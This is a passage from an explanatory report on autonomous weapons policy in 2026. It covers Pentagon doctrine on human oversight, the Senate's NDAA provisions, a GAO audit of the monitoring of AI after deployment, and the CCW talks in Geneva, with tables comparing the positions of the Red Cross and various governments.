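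If "actions" means attacks, this moves people from in the loop to on the loop, or even out of it. It could also mean smaller steps, such as sending a drone for a closer look. Either way, the doctrine doesn't remove a legal barrier, because the directive already allows weapons that attack without a person's approval. But it is new for the Pentagon's own procedures to treat such systems as something the armed forces may need.

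The same document warns commanders about relying too much on AI without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area, whatever software they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. That may be true of current practice, since the chapter is about the future.

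It is uncertain how well people would do the monitoring that the doctrine foresees, because none of the experiments described earlier tested it.

### What the Senate wants to put into law

Congress could turn some of this policy into law through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that in this version the committee largely supports the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons and urges the department to make the most of them.

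For the stage before activation, the bill would make the directive's review process a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to make sure that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, although the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

The bill would require more than the directive after a weapon is activated. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control. Read literally, these requirements would rule out the basic munition, and probably Harpy if the United States wanted to buy it. The version with a radio link might comply, but an enemy could jam the link, so the law would have to specify whether a weapon still complies when its operator can't reach it.

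Weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind their choice of targets, and the department would have to maintain a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses could reveal errors that have not yet hurt anyone, such as wrongly including fire engines in the target profile. The database probably wouldn't record a commander's mistaken decision not to deploy a weapon, so it could make caution look safer than it is.

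The bill would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS points out, doesn't specify what that judgment should involve. It would also forbid using AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The House committee's version is much shorter. It requires the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves more of the details to the department.

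After the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain, with the biggest disputes over money and Iran. On 3 December negotiators expected to release an agreed text within days, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*, and Congress has passed the bill every year for half a century. In early December it was not yet public whether that text included the Senate's rules on autonomous weapons.

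### Who checks the weapon after it enters service

Monitoring rules help only if someone follows them. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of how the Pentagon applies its own principles for responsible AI. According to the review, the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February, from target recognition to AI agents.

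KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that auditors surveyed officials from ten projects. Officials from three projects didn't know whether their systems would be continuously monitored after deployment. Those from four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's principles, and those from six had identified risks in using their systems in operations.

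"Deployment" here means putting a system into service, so the question is mainly about tracking its performance over time, not about an operator watching one attack. Tracking also affects the deployment decision in the narrower sense. If a munition starts misidentifying a new type of farm lorry as a launcher and nobody is tracking its results, commanders will keep choosing search areas based on test figures that are no longer accurate.

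Three out of ten is weak evidence about the other 368 projects. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The ten weren't all weapons, some were at an early stage, and an official who doesn't know about monitoring may work on a project that will have it. The principles also come from a memo that officials are expected to follow but that isn't binding. The directive separately requires monitoring for autonomous weapons, so an official on such a project ought to know about it before fielding.

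The office that promotes these principles is short of staff. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts by February, and that 29 of 64 planned measures were incomplete in April. A council meant to share solutions between parts of the Pentagon didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with auditors' recommendations on staffing and the council but hadn't carried them out by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

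### The UN draft and the November conference

The UN expert group's December 2025 draft calls for human judgement and control suited to the context in which a weapon is used. The wording combines "judgment", the term the United States prefers, with "control", the term many other governments want. The phrase "suited to the context" does not specify how much of either is enough.

The draft is more specific about settings. It builds on the group's 2023 report, in which governments agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target a weapon can attack and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation. These limits closely match the target profile, search time, search area and number of shots that a commander fixes before launch. They don't include a firing threshold, and because they apply only "when necessary", each government can judge when a limit is needed.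 The group changed its text again before adopting a final report in September 2026, so the draft is a better guide to the direction of the talks than to what every government accepted.

In November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide what should follow. Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*, a newsletter that compares press reports of the conference, describes three proposals and outcomes that are easiest to see side by side:

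| | Time allowed | Task |
|---|---|---|
| The chair's proposal | Two years | Negotiate a legally binding protocol |
| The American proposal | Five years | Work towards a nonbinding instrument |
| The agreed mandate | Two years | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus |

Some governments rejected the word "negotiate", according to Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference. The instrument that states are to elaborate by 2028 may therefore create no legal obligations. Nearly a hundred countries had wanted binding rules quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

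Diplomats accused Russia of raising procedural objections to use up time at the conference, and some formal sessions didn't take place as a result. But the same diplomats thought the American delegates were looking for a text everyone could accept.

Press accounts conflict on what France and Germany wanted. The Guardian listed them among the countries that preferred a nonbinding agreement, but NPR counted them among at least fifty countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules. NPR made its count at the start of the conference, so the two governments may have changed their positions during the week, or one of the reports may be wrong.

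### What governments and the Red Cross want at each stage

The International Committee of the Red Cross has called for new binding rules since 2021. The other positions in this table come from several years of government statements and working papers in the UN talks, and some details may have changed.

| | Before activation | After activation | Form of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Cross | Ban weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people. Limit the rest by target, area, duration, scale and situation | A person supervises and can intervene or switch the weapon off in time | Binding |
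| States seeking a treaty | Ban some weapons and regulate the rest, often along similar lines | Meaningful human control, though they disagree on what this involves | Binding, and soon |
| United States | Testing, review and appropriate human judgment | No general requirement for a person to approve or be able to stop each attack | Nonbinding |
| Russia | Apply existing law, with each state choosing its own methods of control | Intervention by an operator is one possible method | No new treaty |
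| China | Ban a narrowly defined class of "unacceptable" weapons | People must be able to suspend any acceptable weapon at any time | Binding, once states agree on a definition |

The Red Cross doesn't ask for a person to approve every attack, and it would accept a ship's gun that shoots at missiles while a person supervises it. It is most concerned about weapons aimed at people, partly because a machine may not recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. Georgia Hinds, one of its legal advisers, also objects to letting an algorithm determine "life-and-death decisions", an objection similar to Heyns's.

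The American and Russian governments both consider existing law sufficient, but for partly different reasons. The United States has argued that autonomous functions can help commanders carry out their intentions and reduce harm to civilians, and it is willing to write down good practice. Russia puts more weight on each state's right to decide how it controls its own weapons.

China's position is stricter in wording than in effect. In a 2022 working paper, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and can learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, hardly any would qualify. The basic munition has the first three but not the last two, because it searches for one class of target and its software doesn't change in flight. It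 also fails China's standard for an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend it, so the paper leaves its status unclear.

The radio link matters under several of these positions. The Red Cross would object to the basic munition even over an empty desert, because nobody could supervise it. It might accept the same search with a reliable link and an attentive operator. American policy could allow both versions if the tests were good enough, and Russia would leave the choice to the state that owned the munition.

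Because the convention works by consensus, any one of its 128 members can block a binding protocol in 2028. Governments that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as was done in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines. The mine ban binds only the countries that joined it, and the United States, Russia and China never did.
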